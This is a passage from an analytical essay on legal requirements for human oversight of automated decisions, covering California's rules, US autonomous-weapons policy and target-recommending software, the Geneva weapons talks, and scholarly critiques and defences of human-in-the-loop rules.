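The middle condition covers some of the framing. A recruiter who reads only the software's score and written reason does not count as involved if the candidate's application contains relevant information she has not read. But a recruiter who carefully reads 20 complete applications meets the definition, at least for those 20, even if the software has hidden 980 others. The definition also leaves unclear whether "change" means choosing any lawful option or only another one on the screen.

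An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that a reviewer treats as a key factor. The agency dropped those words in 2025, rejecting a test much like the European court's. A lender in California can therefore rely heavily on a score and remain outside the rules if its reviewer meets the three conditions. Businesses must comply with the duties, which include notices and in many cases a chance to opt out, by 1 January 2027. The rules do not cover government benefits offices.

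### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its central requirement is that weapon systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither this version nor its predecessor makes clear what an appropriate level is or who decides.

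The vagueness is partly deliberate. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats defended it in 2016 by arguing that the right amount of judgment varies with the setting. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile has less time to deliberate than planners choosing a building to bomb next week. This is a good reason not to fix one level for every weapon, but a weaker one for omitting any way to tell whether a given level was enough.

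The phrase is older than the current version of the directive, which dates from January 2023 and may be replaced. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The update was due at the beginning of September.

Congress may also add detail. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill keeps the phrase about human judgment. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would also require operator supervision, a way to intervene, and records of the data and logic used to select targets. Those records would help with framing more than another approval step would, because an investigator could check which possible targets the software considered and why it ranked them as it did. The House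 version is less specific. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported at the end of November 2026 that leaders of the two committees were still working on a joint text.

### Software that only recommends targets

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. DiNapoli points out in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover software that nominates targets, unless that software is part of a weapon.

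DiNapoli, an American military lawyer, gives the example of three programs that the US Army tested together in 2020. TITAN combined data from many sensors, Prometheus recognised threats in the data and produced coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched each target with a weapon. Together, they covered the first three of the four stages described by Parasuraman and colleagues, from acquiring information to selecting an action. An Army legal adviser observed that none of the three was a weapon system, so the directive did not govern them.

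Suppose software proposes 40 buildings and an operator approves 38 of them in an hour. Under the definitions, a missile that then flies to one of the 38 is semi-autonomous, because the operator selected the target. The classification would be the same if she had found the building herself.

DiNapoli is nearly right to conclude that target-nominating software has no publicly available rules of its own, but the department's general AI principles do apply to it. These require, for example, that relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology. *The End of the Loop* proposes that the department adopt meaningful human control for the whole targeting process, and counts control as meaningful if a person can "understand and shape its outcomes".

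In one example, DiNapoli applies this test to an intelligence analyst who writes careful instructions asking an AI platform for ten priority targets. The analyst seems to be in charge, but DiNapoli considers her control an illusion if the developer does not understand how the platform produces its list. The problem is real, but the example makes too much depend on the developer. Even if the developer understood the program perfectly, the analyst might not know which target ranked eleventh and was left off the list.

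The law of war covers the choice of targets in more detail than the directive does. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. This duty requires a comparison, and an officer who receives one proposal at a time has nothing to compare it with. If the software left out the safer target, she could attack the wrong one without knowing she had a choice. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, although the duty to verify targets also binds states as customary law.

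American military doctrine is moving towards less human initiative. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes revised targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The guidance envisions a change from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". Under the directive's definitions, that statement could be true even if software drew up every target list that officers approved.

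### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are excessively harmful or indiscriminate. In 2026 their group of experts finished a report containing "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations wanted states to turn these elements into a binding protocol within a year.

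The states met from 16 to 20 November 2026 and reached agreement early the next morning. According to A News, the group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and will make recommendations on its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN vote the month before.

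Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules quickly and that arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them. Decisions under the convention need every state's agreement, so a few states can block what most want. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that summarises press coverage, says that the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument because some countries rejected the word "negotiate".

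Even a binding instrument might not cover a system like Lavender. A working draft that the experts discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. If the final instrument keeps that description, it will not cover a program that lists suspects for officers to approve, however little time the officers spend on each name.

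The scope is narrow for a practical reason. A treaty on everything that helps soldiers choose targets would have to cover maps, databases and satellite pictures, and states that cannot agree on weapons would be unlikely to agree on those. The drawback is that the rules would apply when a machine attacks on its own but not when a hurried officer approves the same attack because the machine recommended it.

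| Text | What it requires of the person | How far it reaches into the framing | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Can understand, override and stop the system | Must understand its limits, but nobody has to widen the list | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | The decision is not "solely" automated | Covers a score that others draw on strongly; lists of options are untested | In force |
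| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | "Meaningful" involvement | The extent of profiling counts | In force |
| California's rules | Analyses the output and other relevant information | Covers the evidence in a case, not the choice of cases | Businesses must comply by January 2027 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels" of judgment | Excludes software that only recommends targets | 2023 version; update ordered in June 2026 |
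| Weapons convention | Not yet agreed | May leave out software that only recommends | Two-year mandate; legal force undecided |

### Forty-one policies and nine roles

Some scholars think more careful wording would not solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies and found three approaches: restricting decisions made solely by machines, requiring that a person be free to override the output, and requiring that the person's involvement be meaningful. As Crick recounts, Green argues that such policies often rely on people to do tasks that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, and may give false reassurance about flawed systems.

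Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification. This review could address how the system frames the options, because somebody could ask, before the benefits system processes any claims, why it looks only for overpayments. It would not help with unusual cases that nobody anticipated.

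In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers often add a human to the loop without specifying that person's role. They identify nine possible roles. The person may correct errors, act as a backup in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those affected, or bear responsibility. The person may also stand in for other people or for human values, slow the process down, preserve a human job, or help users deal with the system.

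Framing affects these roles differently. The benefits officer slows the process down and keeps her job no matter how short her list of options is. But she cannot correct an error if the correction is not on the list, and she gives poor reasons for a decision if the system wrote them for her. A law that does not specify which role the human must perform is therefore easy to satisfy, because the office can point to whichever one she performs.

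The three law professors also say that a system combining a person and a machine may have the weaknesses of both, and that people often make the mistake of assuming the strengths simply add up. They want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines, and warn that focusing on the person at the end can hide faults in the design.

One of their examples is the American destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain, but federal investigators found that the design of a fairly new touchscreen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli retells the case as an example of a moral crumple zone and cites a report that nobody responsible for the technology faced any known consequences.

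### Reasons to keep the requirement

Green's evidence is strong on what operators fail to catch, but whether a human-in-the-loop requirement does harm depends on what would happen without it. Suppose staff working alone make 60 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, a system alone makes 100, and the system with an operator makes 80. If legislators accept the system only because the law promises an operator, the requirement has raised mistakes from 60 to 80, even though the operator prevents 20. If the office would have installed the system anyway, the requirement has reduced mistakes from 100 to 80.

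Green's concern applies better when a government is deciding whether to adopt a controversial system than when a system is already in use and nobody proposes to remove it. In the second case, abolishing the requirement would remove the operator's 20 corrections without changing how the system frames the options.

Requiring approval also slows a system down, which limits how much it can do. At the reported speed, Cigna's 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At four minutes each, they would have taken 20,000 hours, and the company would probably have denied fewer claims or hired many more doctors. A regulator can therefore strengthen a requirement that is nominal today, for example by setting a minimum time per case or requiring the doctor to open the file, whereas without an approval step it would have to create one first.

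Slowing a system down can delay payments to claimants who are owed money. A legislator could therefore require an officer's approval for suspensions and let payments go through automatically. The officer would then spend her time on the cases in which a mistake does the most harm, although the system would still choose the options she saw.

The SCHUFA case provides another reason. The woman who was refused a loan wanted to know how the company had calculated her score, but the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision depends on whether the decision falls under Article 22. SCHUFA replied that its customers made the decisions. If the law had no rule about decisions made without human involvement, that reply would not have led the court to examine how much those customers relied on the score.
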